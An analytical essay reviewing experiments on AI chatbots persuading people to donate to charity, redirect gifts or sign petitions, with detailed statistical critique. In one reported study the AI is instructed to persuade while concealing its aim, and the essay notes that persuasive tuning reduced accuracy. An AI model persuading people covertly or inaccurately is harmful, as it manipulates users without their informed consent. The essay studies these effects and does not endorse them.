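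The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but some could probably tell from the length and speed of the replies. In the paper's first study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an AI would do if everyone took it for a human.

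### Pence per conversation

The effects below are in percentage points of the £1 bonus, so one point is one penny per conversation. They are adjusted for participants' age, politics, support for the charity and willingness to donate before the chat.

| | AI against control | Canvassers against control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version of the paper | 21.3 | 6.6 | 14.7 (11.3 to 18.1) |
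| Earlier version | 17.2 | 6.4 | 10.8 (6.4 to 15.1) |

Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised 21.3p more and a conversation with a canvasser raised 6.6p more.

The latest version of the paper says the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Early coverage said "nearly three times", which fits the older figures. It's better not to rely on either ratio, because the canvassers' effect is small and uncertain. In the earlier version, its 95% interval ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. With a lead of 14.7p, the AI would be over eight times as effective as the canvassers if they added 2p, but little more than twice as effective if they added 12p. The AI's lead in pence is much less sensitive to this uncertainty.

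The interval around the 14.7p lead implies that gifts had a standard deviation of roughly 43p. On that basis, the effect against the control group was about d = 0.5 for the AI and 0.15 for the canvassers, and the AI's lead over the canvassers was about 0.34. That lead is more than twice the AI's lead of 0.13 in the second Tilburg experiment. The canvassers' 0.15 is almost exactly what Saeri and colleagues estimated for the average fundraising technique. The canvassers therefore seem to have done about as well in typed chat as fundraising methods usually do, and the AI did unusually well.

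The conversations were an inefficient way to raise money. At £140 an hour, a canvasser holding ten-minute conversations back to back would cost about £23 per conversation and raise an extra 6.6p from each. The researchers were paying to test persuasive skill, and a charity would need to know how much difference that skill makes when donors can give £20 or £200.

### More donors and larger gifts

The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser (95% interval 2.6 to 9.5). Among those who gave, the average gift was 12.9p higher with the AI (10.0 to 15.8).

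If 80 of every 100 people who talked to a canvasser gave, and they gave 60p on average, the total would be £48. Based on these two figures, 86 would give an average of 72.9p after talking to the AI, for a total of £62.69. The difference is £14.69 per hundred people, which almost exactly matches the AI's lead of 14.7p per person. At those rates, about three quarters of the lead came from larger gifts and a quarter from extra donors. Real giving rates may have been somewhat different, but 80% is plausible, since 79% of the people who read the WWF ads gave something.

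The 12.9p figure is hard to interpret because the conversations helped decide who became a donor. The researchers assigned people to the AI or a canvasser at random, so the two whole groups should have been about equally generous to begin with, but the donors in each group may not have been. If the AI won over some reluctant people whom a canvasser would not have, only the AI's donors would include such people.

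In the example, the AI's 86 donors might be the 80 who would have given to a canvasser anyway, plus six who would not. If those six gave only 20p each, the other 80 must have given about 77p on average, 17p more than they would have given a canvasser. If the six gave the whole pound, the other 80 gave about 71p on average, only 11p more. The 12.9p is therefore not quite the amount by which the AI raised the gifts of people who would have donated either way. The overall lead doesn't have this problem, because it counts everyone, including people who gave nothing.

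Dropout is not a serious concern either. Only 3.5% of people matched with a partner never reached the donation question, and the dropout rate did not differ detectably between groups.

### Why did the AI do better?

After the conversation, participants rated their partner on 14 statements, two for each of seven ways in which a fundraiser might get somebody to give. Besides impact-efficacy, these were:

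- stirring the person's emotions
- getting them to plan how they will give ("implementation intentions")
- treating them as the kind of person who helps ("identity labeling")
- moving from a small commitment to a larger one
- making them expect to regret refusing
- informing them about the problem itself

The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, and on all 14 statements. Participants also thought it made stronger arguments, taught them more, and was more enjoyable to talk to and more empathetic. The empathy result is surprising, because empathy is where one would most expect a professional fundraiser to do better than a machine.

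But we can't tell from the ratings why the AI raised more. The researchers told it to use only impact-efficacy, but its biggest leads were on implementation intentions (15.0 points) and moving to larger commitments (12.6 points), with impact-efficacy third at 10.3. Claude may have used several strategies despite its instructions, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have given high marks for everything, a problem that also affects the studies of AI labels.

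Reading the transcripts would show which strategies the AI used. To find out which strategies raised money, researchers could have one group of AIs talk only about impact and another only about the size of the problem.

The speed and length of the AI's replies could also explain its lead. In the paper's policy studies, an AI held to roughly a debater's speed and message length did no better than coached debaters. The researchers didn't run this test on donations, so we don't know whether Claude would still have beaten the canvassers with 50-word messages that took a minute and a half to arrive.

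Why the AI did better may not matter to a charity that uses it in live chat, since the charity has no reason to slow it down. It matters more to a charity considering AI for phone calls, where nobody can take in 300 words at once. Much of the AI's lead might disappear in speech if it came from supplying more facts than a person could type, but the lead might remain if it came from choosing better facts or asking for money at a better moment.

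### Four and a half months later

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 decision. They detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on that decision.

The first result still matters, because the money people gave in the spring went to Save the Children. But it gives a charity no reason to think that one good conversation creates a more generous supporter, and getting someone to give every year is much more useful than getting them to give once.

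The follow-up's precision depends on how many people came back. If half of each group did, and gifts varied as much as before, the 95% interval for the AI's effect relative to the control group would extend about 7p either way. The follow-up would then almost certainly have detected the AI's original 21.3p effect if it had lasted, but could easily have missed a remaining effect of 5p. It would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the canvassers' 6.6p effect, even if all of it had lasted. The main limitation is the control group of 341, because the effects of both the AI and the canvassers are measured against it.

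So the AI's effect very probably shrank a lot, but it is hard to say anything about the canvassers' effect. People might also have given less the second time if they had felt tricked by the AI's appeal or thought they had done their share, but no such drop was detectable.

### Was it a fair contest?

Canvassers normally talk to people in person, so they can smile, notice that somebody is hurrying and change their tone. They also benefit from the social pressure that DellaVigna and colleagues measured in door-to-door fundraising, most of which is missing in live chat.

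The paper acknowledges that people might be more or less persuasive by voice, by video or in person. It cites two political studies as reasons not to expect a large difference. In one, video did only slightly better than text, and in the other, adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. These studies are relevant but not decisive, because refusing to give to charity may make people feel mean in a way that refusing to change their minds about a policy does not. The paper's finding that AI beats canvassers in typed chat is not enough to show that a charity should replace the people at its stalls.

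The rules also barred the canvassers from pasting in prepared text. This kept them from using a chatbot, which makes sense if the aim is to compare a person with a machine. But a charity that employed people to answer donors online would surely let them keep a file of good answers with checked facts and figures. That would narrow the gap in both speed and information. The canvassers in this study may have known what to say but not had time to type it.

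Only the AI was also given a set strategy. If telling people exactly what their money does is a good way of asking for £1, then some of the AI's lead came from the strategy, and canvassers with the same instruction might have done better too. But the canvassers could use any approach and had a week to think about it, and their firm had years of experience with this charity, so one might expect them to find a good strategy without help. Still, giving them the AI's instructions would have been easy, and it would have separated the effect of the strategy from the effect of the AI.

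The canvassers' incentives may not have been ideal either. Earlier in the project, the researchers paid debaters a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The canvassers instead got a high hourly wage and a chance at one of four prizes, so those who didn't expect to come near the top had little financial reason to try harder in the fortieth conversation than in the first. All 18 canvassers also came from a single firm. The statistical model allows for differences between persuaders, but it can't show how fundraisers trained elsewhere would have done.

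The objection about money is more serious for a charity than for the science. AppcoUK's donors had given Save the Children an average of about £36.50 each of their own money, while the participants could give at most £1, which they had received only a few minutes earlier. The researchers call the donation "low-stakes" and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring gifts.

A charity that tells donors its chatbot is an AI may not keep the AI's full 14.7p lead over the canvassers. If people who talked to the AI gave about 63p on average, as in the example above, the 22.5% penalty from Xu's crowdfunding experiment would reduce that by 14p, nearly the whole lead. This is only an illustration, since Xu's participants read a story rather than having a conversation, and Talhelm's openly artificial fundraisers lost little or nothing.

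I think the typing is the most serious of these objections. Each of the others could reduce the AI's lead, but that lead is more than twice what the canvassers added, which is probably too much for one missing instruction or a poorly designed bonus to explain.

### People who were paid to listen

Everybody in the experiment was paid to have a conversation, so it did not test whether people would talk to a fundraiser or an AI without being paid. Many people ignore canvassers in the street, and many would ignore a charity's chatbot too.

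Political scientists typically describe this problem by dividing persuasion into two steps: a person has to "receive" a message before she can "accept" it (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). The Save the Children experiment paid participants to receive the message and measured whether they accepted it.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is harder. He cites estimates by Chen and colleagues that include the cost of reaching voters. An AI chatbot cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The chatbot was only a quarter to a half cheaper, even though the conversation itself costs very little.

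By the same reasoning, if the AI raises an extra 21.3p from each conversation and a canvasser raises 6.6p, the AI raises more in total as long as it gets at least roughly 31% as many people to talk. It isn't safe to assume that it would, because a chat box in the corner of a web page may be easier to ignore than a person standing in front of you. However, the AI can talk to thousands of people at once, at any hour, while a charity with 18 canvassers can talk to only 18 people at a time.

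In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites this study among others as evidence that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies, but argues that this ability hasn't carried over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use such a tool, its effects should be visible by now. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expects AI to swing elections, but it applies less to charities, because nobody outside a charity would notice a 10% rise in its online donations, however welcome it was.

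The paper accepts much of this criticism. It notes that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that long text conversations are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to have them.

A charity could measure both steps together on its own website by randomly offering visitors a chat with an AI, a chat with a trained fundraiser, or no chat. It would then have to divide each group's donations by the number of visitors in that group, including those who closed the window without typing.

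## Moving gifts to a more effective charity

In the Save the Children experiment, people donated from their own bonuses. An AI can also try to change which charity people support. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, had people divide $1 between two charities, and an AI's arguments moved a good deal of the money from one to the other. Participants couldn't keep any of the dollar, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI makes people more generous. But it compares a conversation with a written message, and it bears on an old question about whether donors care about evidence.

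### Dividing a dollar twice

The team also described the experiment in a preprint, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*. In the experiment, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets. Some then talked with an LLM that argued for AMF, others read a single LLM-written message that argued for it, and a control group had a conversation about something else. Everyone then divided the dollar again.

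Compared with the control group, people gave AMF 45.9% more after the dialogue and 28.7% more after the static message. (The conference version, with three more participants, has 46.6% for the dialogue.)

These are relative increases, so they don't mean that nearly half of the dollar changed hands. Their value in cents depends on how much the control group gave AMF, which the abstract doesn't state. The table works it out for four possible averages:

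| Control group's gift to AMF | After the static message | After the dialogue | Gain from the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 12.9 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| 20 cents | 25.7 | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| 30 cents | 38.6 | 43.8 | 13.8 |
| 40 cents | 51.5 | 58.4 | 18.4 |

The gain was at most about 31 cents, because a control average above 68 cents would put the dialogue group's average above $1. The examples below use the 30-cent row only as an illustration.

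Asking everyone twice reduces the noise from differences between people, but someone who divides a dollar, hears a speech in favour of AMF and then divides the dollar again can guess what the researchers are hoping for. The control group also decided twice, which accounts for any effect of repetition, but nobody tried to persuade them in between, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of such guessing. Some people may also have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the AI look less persuasive than it was.

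### What the other charities lost

Donations totalled $1 per person in every group, so every cent that AMF gained came from a charity the participant had named as a favourite. If the control group gave AMF 30 cents of each dollar, the dialogue cut the favourites' share by a fifth, from 70 cents to about 56. Caffier and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that talking to an AI led to "higher charitable donations", but only donations to AMF rose.

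White and colleagues' AI had a harder task than the posts at Tilburg because everyone in its study began with a favourite charity, while the six charities at Tilburg were much alike. But people could move 14 cents to AMF without abandoning their favourite, and splitting a dollar is an easy way to be polite to both sides.

Whether moving the money does any good depends on how much better AMF is than the charities that lost it. Suppose that a dollar does one unit of good at the favourite charity and k units at AMF, and that a share s of the dollar goes to AMF. The dollar then does this much good:

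(1 − s) + k·s

Raising AMF's share by Δs adds (k − 1)·Δs. If k is 10, moving 13.8 cents adds 1.24 units, as much as giving the favourite charity an extra $1.24. No ordinary appeal could raise that much extra from somebody who has only a dollar to give. But if k is 1, moving the money adds nothing, and if k is below 1, it lowers the total.

There is a serious case that k is large for many charities. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, counts AMF's nets among the most cost-effective ways it has found to save lives. Its largest grant, $276 million, will help AMF provide 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death averted. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argues that AMF can still use more funding after this grant,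 so small donors can still help. However, few people's favourite charities could produce a comparable estimate, and comparing a bed net with a hospice or a dog shelter also takes moral judgement.

Outside the experiment, changing where a gift goes may also change its size. *Agentic appeals increase charitable giving in an affluent sample of donors* describes two field experiments in which it did. In one, an Ivy League university wrote to 32,174 alumni and let some of them choose which of four priorities their gift would support. Among the richest 5%, those with the choice gave $12.07 more on average. In the other, 10,600 alumni of a public university received letters, and those who could direct their gift to one of two campaigns gave $7.61 more.

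These donors gave more when they had more control. An AI that talks people out of supporting their favourite charity might lead them to give less, if they give to the new one out of duty and without much enthusiasm. If the effective charity does 10 times as much good per dollar as the favourite (k = 10), a donor who raises its share from 30 to 43.8 cents of each dollar could cut her total giving by a quarter and still do as much good as before. If it does only twice as much good (k = 2), she could cut her giving by only about a tenth.

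People can also undo the change. Someone who usually sends $100 a year to an animal shelter may let AMF have more of a researcher's dollar and still send the shelter its $100. The experiment would count her as persuaded, although her own giving hasn't changed.

### A conversation against a single message

AMF received about 13% more after the dialogue than after the static message (1.459 / 1.287), a comparison that doesn't depend on the control average. The static message produced 63% of the dialogue's gain.

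White and colleagues report that the dialogue outperformed the message. In the 30-cent example, its lead would be 5.2 cents. If each group had about 650 people and the gifts to AMF had a standard deviation of 35 cents, the 95% interval would extend 3.8 cents either way. It would extend about 2.7 cents if people's first and second decisions correlated at 0.7. The dialogue is probably better, but its real lead could be half the estimate or one and a half times the estimate.

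A charity may still do better with the static message. The message moves more money in total if it reaches more than 1.6 times as many people as the chatbot, and it is much easier to get someone to read a paragraph than to have a conversation with a chatbot.

The team's conference version attributes the AI's success to personalising its persuasion to each donor, while the preprint attributes it to presenting compelling evidence. The static message's success favours the second explanation, at least for most of the gain. The extra gain from conversation could come from personalisation, but a conversation also takes longer, has room for more facts, answers objections and makes it slightly awkward to ignore the other side. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

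Research on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that personalisation made the difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial issues in the United States. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) attributes AI's persuasive power more to extra training and better prompting than to personalisation or larger models. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and better prompting by as much as 27%, and both worked by getting the AI to use more information.

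Personalisation may matter more for giving than for politics, because an AI that knows somebody's favourite charity can compare AMF with it directly. A political message has no obvious equivalent. Researchers could test this by having some participants read a stranger's conversation with the AI. They would get the same number of words and facts, but about somebody else's favourite charity and doubts. If they moved as much money to AMF as the people who had the conversations, personalisation would be unnecessary.

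### Are donors deaf to evidence?

Donors often support charities that do far less good per dollar than others. White and colleagues argue that compelling enough evidence can influence donors a lot, and that LLMs can supply it. Their view contrasts with the common explanation that people give out of feeling, so evidence has no effect on their giving.

Two members of the team, Thomas Costello and David Rand, had already made this kind of argument about conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggested that earlier corrections had failed because the counterevidence wasn't compelling or tailored enough. Conversations with an AI reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months.

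The phrase "compelling enough" makes the theory impossible to disprove, because whenever evidence fails to move donors, a defender can say it wasn't compelling enough. Testing the theory requires a measure of how compelling the evidence is that doesn't depend on whether people changed their minds, such as independent ratings of its quality.

The AI's success doesn't show that evidence moved people. An AI arguing for bed nets will probably mention children dying of malaria, a fact that also appeals to emotion. The experiment compared the AI's case for AMF with no case at all. A better test would add an equally well-written message that told a story about one sick child and gave no information on cost or results. If that message moved as much money, the old view that donors respond more to emotion than to evidence would still seem plausible.

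People may also have trusted the AI's recommendation without thinking much about its reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons from simply deferring to it, and their conclusion is the title of their paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. So some donors may have moved money to AMF because an AI that sounded knowledgeable said it was better. That would do little harm if the AI is right about AMF, but the same donors would presumably also defer to an AI promoting a worse charity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* gives a related reason for worry, since the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

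Still, earlier evidence suggested that donors do listen to arguments. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* studied persuasion using disputes between two charities because research by Lucius Caviola, one of White's co-authors, and colleagues had found that people change their attitudes in such cases when they get new information. The choice between charities may therefore be one of the easier subjects on which to change people's minds.

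Arguments can also affect whether people give at all. In *Moral suasion and charitable giving* (Balafoutas and Rezaei, 2022), people chose between two ways of dividing money, one of which included a donation to a well-known charity. Some first received a message from another participant. Donations became more common when the message argued that giving has good consequences or is a duty, but not when it appealed to being a virtuous person or to the giver's own interests, or simply told people to donate. Men responded strongly to arguments about consequences, while women responded less to moral arguments of any kind.

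The bare instruction failed, whereas the Salvation Army bell ringers' "Please give today" worked well. The most likely reason is that the ringers stood in front of the shoppers, while a line of text from a stranger is easy to ignore. If so, arguments may matter more online than at a supermarket door.

Talhelm's experiments on AI fundraisers seem to suggest the opposite, since Chicago Booth reports that donations there followed empathy and not judgements of competence. But his participants were deciding whether to keep their tokens or help one particular person. In White's study, the researchers had already decided that the money would go to charity. People may give mainly because of feeling, and facts may then help them choose where to give. This would also fit the finding that information about an issue does little extra to get people to act. However, none of these studies tested the same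 facts and the same story on both decisions.

The dialogue also shifted people's moral attitudes about charitable giving. This could matter more than the immediate increase in gifts, because people who come to believe they ought to give where their money does the most good might apply that to every later gift, which they might not do if they had only learned that bed nets are cheap. But the abstract mentions this shift only for the dialogue, and the static message still raised gifts to AMF by 28.7%. If the message didn't change moral attitudes, most of the money moved without such a change. Readers may already have wanted to do a lot of good but not known that AMF was a way to do it.

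### Donors who ask an AI where to give

The experiment had no human persuader, so it did not test whether AI is better than people at this task. GiveWell's staff have spent years explaining the case for bed nets, and a page of their writing would be a demanding comparison for the static message. For the dialogue, the comparison could be a person who knows the evidence well and answers by text.

In the registered experiment *Donations in the digital age*, participants earn money by doing a task and then use a plain form, a chatbot or a chat with a person to say how much of it they will donate. The design should help to show whether merely having somebody to answer changes how much people give, but not whether it changes which charity they choose.

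Chatbots may be better suited to redirecting gifts than to raising new ones, because some donors already ask them for advice. *Answer engine optimisation*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective giving, notes that people increasingly consult LLMs about charity, and finds that the answers include ideas about effectiveness to varying degrees. A donor who asks a chatbot where to send $100 has started the conversation herself, so nobody has to pay her to listen. But an ordinary chatbot, unlike White's AI, doesn't have the job of arguing for AMF. It may just list some well-known charities, or help her give to the one she already had in mind.

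## Changing minds versus getting people to give or sign

The AI in White and colleagues' study changed both where people sent a dollar and what they thought about giving, but the two may not always change together. Most experiments on AI persuasion only ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after a conversation, because opinions are much cheaper to measure than donations. If the methods that change opinions also raise money, charities can learn from all of that research.

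Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this assumption in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using real petitions and real money. Their AI got many more people to act, but they found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most action.

### Signing a real petition

The team ran two studies with UK residents from Prolific, one with 8,000 people in September 2025 and one with 9,950 in March 2026. The 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people, so about 3,200 seem to have taken part in both. Each study used eight petitions by real organisations. For example, Save the Children wanted the government to scrap the two-child limit on benefits, the Woodland Trust wanted it to protect trees, and Compassion in World Farming wanted to end the suffering of mother pigs.

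The researchers randomly assigned each participant one petition. About a fifth, the control group, chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The rest talked with an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for the petition and for the organisation on seven-point scales. A window then opened where they could sign with their name and email address, which went straight to the petition's website.

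Signing is free, but people who sign put their name to a cause and hand over an email address, which is more than most persuasion experiments require. The first study also measured three other behaviours. Participants received a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. They could do a repetitive clicking task that earned the organisation 3p per click, up to £3. They could also redirect the money raised to GiveWell.

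| Behaviour | Effect of the AI against control |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition, first study | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signing the petition, second study | +19.7 percentage points |
| Share of the bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) |
| Leaving the money with the organisation | +11.3 percentage points |
| Clicks for the organisation | +2.3 clicks |

The signing results are impressive. In the second study, about one person in five signed but would not have done so after a chat about something else. The clicking result is much weaker, because the extra 2.3 clicks are worth about 7p to the organisation and the effect depended on a single petition.

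The donation effect was also small. If gifts varied as much as in the later Save the Children contest with canvassers, 4.9 points is a d of about 0.11, a little below Saeri and colleagues' estimate for an ordinary fundraising technique. In the Save the Children contest, the AI raised giving by 21.3 points, more than four times as much. Both experiments measured gifts, so the gap can't be due to people parting with a signature more easily than with money. It is better explained by what each AI asked for. The AI in the petition study argued for a signature, and the donation was a side effect, while the Save the Children AI asked for a donation. The Salvation Army's bell ringers showed how much a direct request can matter. The two experiments also used different models and causes, so the request may not account for the whole gap.

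Signing may also have made some people feel they had done their part and others feel more committed to the cause. Everybody had the chance to sign, so the study can't show which reaction was more common.

The GiveWell result contrasts uncomfortably with White and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI moved money towards a charity with strong evidence behind it. This time, an AI arguing for a campaign kept money away from GiveWell, which looks for such charities. If GiveWell would have spent the money better, the AI made the gifts do less good. People seem to have moved towards whichever cause they had just heard about, which helps any charity that can afford a chatbot, good or bad.

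### Do opinions predict action?

On average, the AI changed both attitudes and behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether the conditions that changed attitudes more also changed behaviour more. The first study combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive prompt, giving 15 combinations, each with an average effect on opinion and on signing. If attitude experiments are a good guide to behaviour, the combinations with the largest effects on opinion should also tend to have the largest effects on signing.

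The conditions and strategies that changed minds most were not reliably the ones that got the most people to give or sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

But 15 and eight are very small numbers for a correlation. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which chance errors roughly follow a bell curve:

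z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On that scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions. For the first study, z is 0.05 and the standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. The interval for z runs from about −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. The same steps give correlations from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second study. Pooling the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51.

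So the data don't show whether the methods that change the most minds get moderately more signatures, somewhat fewer, or about the same number. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the 15 conditions of the first study reuse the same five models and so aren't fully independent.

Noise also tends to lower the measured correlation. Each strategy in the second study had about 1,000 people, so its measured effect on signing had a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The eight effects seem to have spanned about 7.5 points, which for eight numbers typically means a standard deviation of about 2.6. On these figures, chance could account for over a third of the variance between strategies. If the attitude results were equally noisy, a perfect relation between the true effects on attitudes and on signing would show up as a correlation of only about 0.6, which is inside the interval for the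 second study.

The correlations rule out a very tight link between the *measured* effects, which matters to anyone choosing an appeal by testing it on opinions. Suppose the true effects of eight strategies on signing have a standard deviation of 2 points. A charity that knew these effects and picked the best strategy would gain about 2.8 points, on average, over one that picked at random. If it instead picked the strategy that changed opinions most, it would gain about 1.4 points on average if the correlation between effects on opinions and on signing were 0.5, and nothing if it were zero.

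The low correlations are more surprising because people rated their support for the petition just before deciding whether to sign it. Someone who has just said that she strongly supports a petition might feel silly closing the window without signing a few seconds later, so this order should, if anything, have tied signing more closely to attitudes.

The results don't contradict the finding by White, Starfelt Sutton and Zhao that people with warmer attitudes towards donating have stronger intentions to donate. That correlation compares people with each other, so people who like a charity more could give it more even if the best way to make people like it is a poor way to get them to give.

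### An older literature that disagrees

O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using a much larger body of evidence. He examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The direction and size of the differences between versions were "strikingly similar" whether the researchers had measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour, and O'Keefe recommends measuring intentions as a convenient way to test messages before using them.

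I don't think the petition study overturns this, because its correlations are too imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured attitudes, asking people how much they supported the petition and the organisation, and then recorded what they did. They didn't ask how likely people were to sign, which is the kind of measure O'Keefe found most useful and might have predicted signing quite well.

The two bodies of work also compare different things. When an AI gets someone to decide exactly when she will sign, the method is meant to produce an action without changing her opinion, so there is no reason to expect it to do well in an attitude test. Two drafts of the same letter usually differ in less fundamental ways, and the draft that people find more convincing may well raise more money too. When the differences between drafts are small, as they usually are in fundraising, results for attitudes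 and behaviour will look similar partly because both are close to zero.

So a charity choosing between two drafts can probably still follow O'Keefe's advice and ask readers whether they would give. It should be more careful when choosing between a fact-filled appeal and one that asks for a pledge.

### Eight ways to get a signature

The best evidence for a gap between opinions and actions comes from the second study, where the researchers assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Six each used one idea from research on persuasion, the seventh was to give information about the issue, and the eighth allowed any approach. The examples in the table are invented and show how the AI might argue for the Woodland Trust's petition.

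| Strategy | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouses empathy and outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice | Describes a crew felling a 300-year-old oak in an afternoon |
| Implementation intentions | Gets the person to plan when, where and how to act | Agrees with her that she will sign as soon as the chat ends |
| Identity labelling | Treats the person as somebody who acts on her values | Tells a keen walker that she is the kind of person who stands up for woods |
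| Commitment escalation | Moves from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | Asks whether trees matter, then whether she would help, then whether she will sign |
| Anticipated regret | Has the person imagine how she will feel if she does nothing | Asks how she would feel if her local wood disappeared |
| Issue information | Gives facts and expert findings about the problem | Explains how many old trees have no legal protection |
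| Impact-efficacy information | Gives evidence of what one person's action achieves | Explains what earlier petitions changed and how many signatures they needed |
| All combined | Chooses freely among the other seven, or uses none | Starts with the facts and ends with a pledge |

Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points over the control group, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy. This 7.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since with about 1,000 people in each group, its 95% interval is at its widest about 3 to 12 points.

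In both studies, the team found evidence that information drove the changes in attitude, but no evidence that it drove changes in behaviour. The analysis was exploratory in the first study, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data. They registered it in advance for the second.

An AI that stuck to facts about the issue still got about 16 more people in every hundred to sign, a result most campaigners would be very pleased with. The other strategies differed little from one another, so the study is a reason for a charity to do more than describe the problem, but it is not much help in choosing what to add.

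Facts about an issue may do less to get people to sign because many people who read a petition about child poverty already think child poverty is bad. More evidence that it is bad gives them little reason to sign if they weren't already going to. Evidence that signing works might get them to sign, and so might asking whether they will. An AI using the combined strategy could do either and drop whatever wasn't working as the conversation went on, so it is impossible to tell which part of the strategy helped.

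Impact-efficacy information did well enough here that the researchers had the AI use it against canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. But the strategies differed so little that this choice is no reason to think it was the best one for raising money. An AI that could combine all seven strategies might have beaten the canvassers by more.

The newer strategies probably don't account for all of the increase in the effect on signing, from 12.8 points to 19.7. The second study also replaced two of the eight petitions and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that study, issue information, which is close to what many of the first study's prompts asked for, raised signing by 16.2 points. This rough comparison suggests that about half of the improvement would have happened without any new strategy.

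### Supporters and doubters

The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who weren't yet convinced, and it got action mostly from people who already supported the petition.

The limits of the scale explain part of this. In the first study, the researchers counted people as supporters if they rated the petition above 5 on the seven-point scale. A supporter who starts at 6 can rise by only one point and one who starts at 7 can't rise at all, while someone who starts at 3 can rise by four.

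The scale can't explain why supporters were the ones who signed, but research on voting offers a good explanation. In *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009) re-analysed 11 field experiments on campaigns to raise turnout. They propose that a campaign moves only the people who are close to indifferent between voting and staying at home, and that general interest in the election determines who those people are.

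The same idea applies to petitions. Suppose each person signs if their willingness to sign is above a threshold. Suppose also that willingness follows a bell curve within any group, and that a conversation with an AI raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation.

Among doubters, whose average is two standard deviations below the threshold, the share who sign rises from about 2% to 7%. Among mild supporters, whose average is at the threshold, the share rises from 50% to 69%. Among devoted supporters, whose average is two standard deviations above the threshold, it rises from 98% to 99%. The AI's appeal moves all three groups by the same amount, but if the groups are the same size, about three quarters of the new signatures come from the mild supporters. Most doubters still don't sign, even though they may have changed their minds a good deal.

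This could also explain the low correlations between attitudes and behaviour. A prompt that mainly wins over doubters will raise attitude scores but add few signatures, while one that mainly gets supporters to act will add many signatures but barely change attitude scores, because supporters already score near the top of the scale. If the conditions include both kinds of prompt, the correlation can be close to zero even though the AI is persuading people in every condition.

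A charity that wants money this month should therefore probably use its chatbot to approach people who like it but haven't given, such as newsletter readers or people who have signed its petitions. Regular donors are already over the threshold, at least for their usual gift, and strangers who doubt the cause are too far below it. This advice changes when an event such as a heavily reported earthquake lowers the threshold, because one conversation may then be enough to get a gift from people who would normally ignore an aid charity.

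A charity that appeals only to its supporters will eventually run out of them. Doubters who become mildly sympathetic give nothing now, but they may become mild supporters by next year if the change lasts. An experiment that counts only same-day signatures or donations doesn't measure the AI's effect on these people.

### From signatures to gifts

The petition study makes it harder to use experiments on opinions as evidence about fundraising. An AI that argues for a policy better than people do because it gives more facts may have a smaller lead when the aim is to get somebody to act. The contest with canvassers suggests that an AI can also have a large lead in getting people to act, but testing this required a separate experiment with real money.

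This may also help explain why AI persuasion looks so strong in studies but is so hard to see in the world, a puzzle Tadepalli raises. Much of the evidence he cites concerns people's views, which can shift without anybody voting, signing or paying. But this can only be part of the explanation, since many people in this study did sign.

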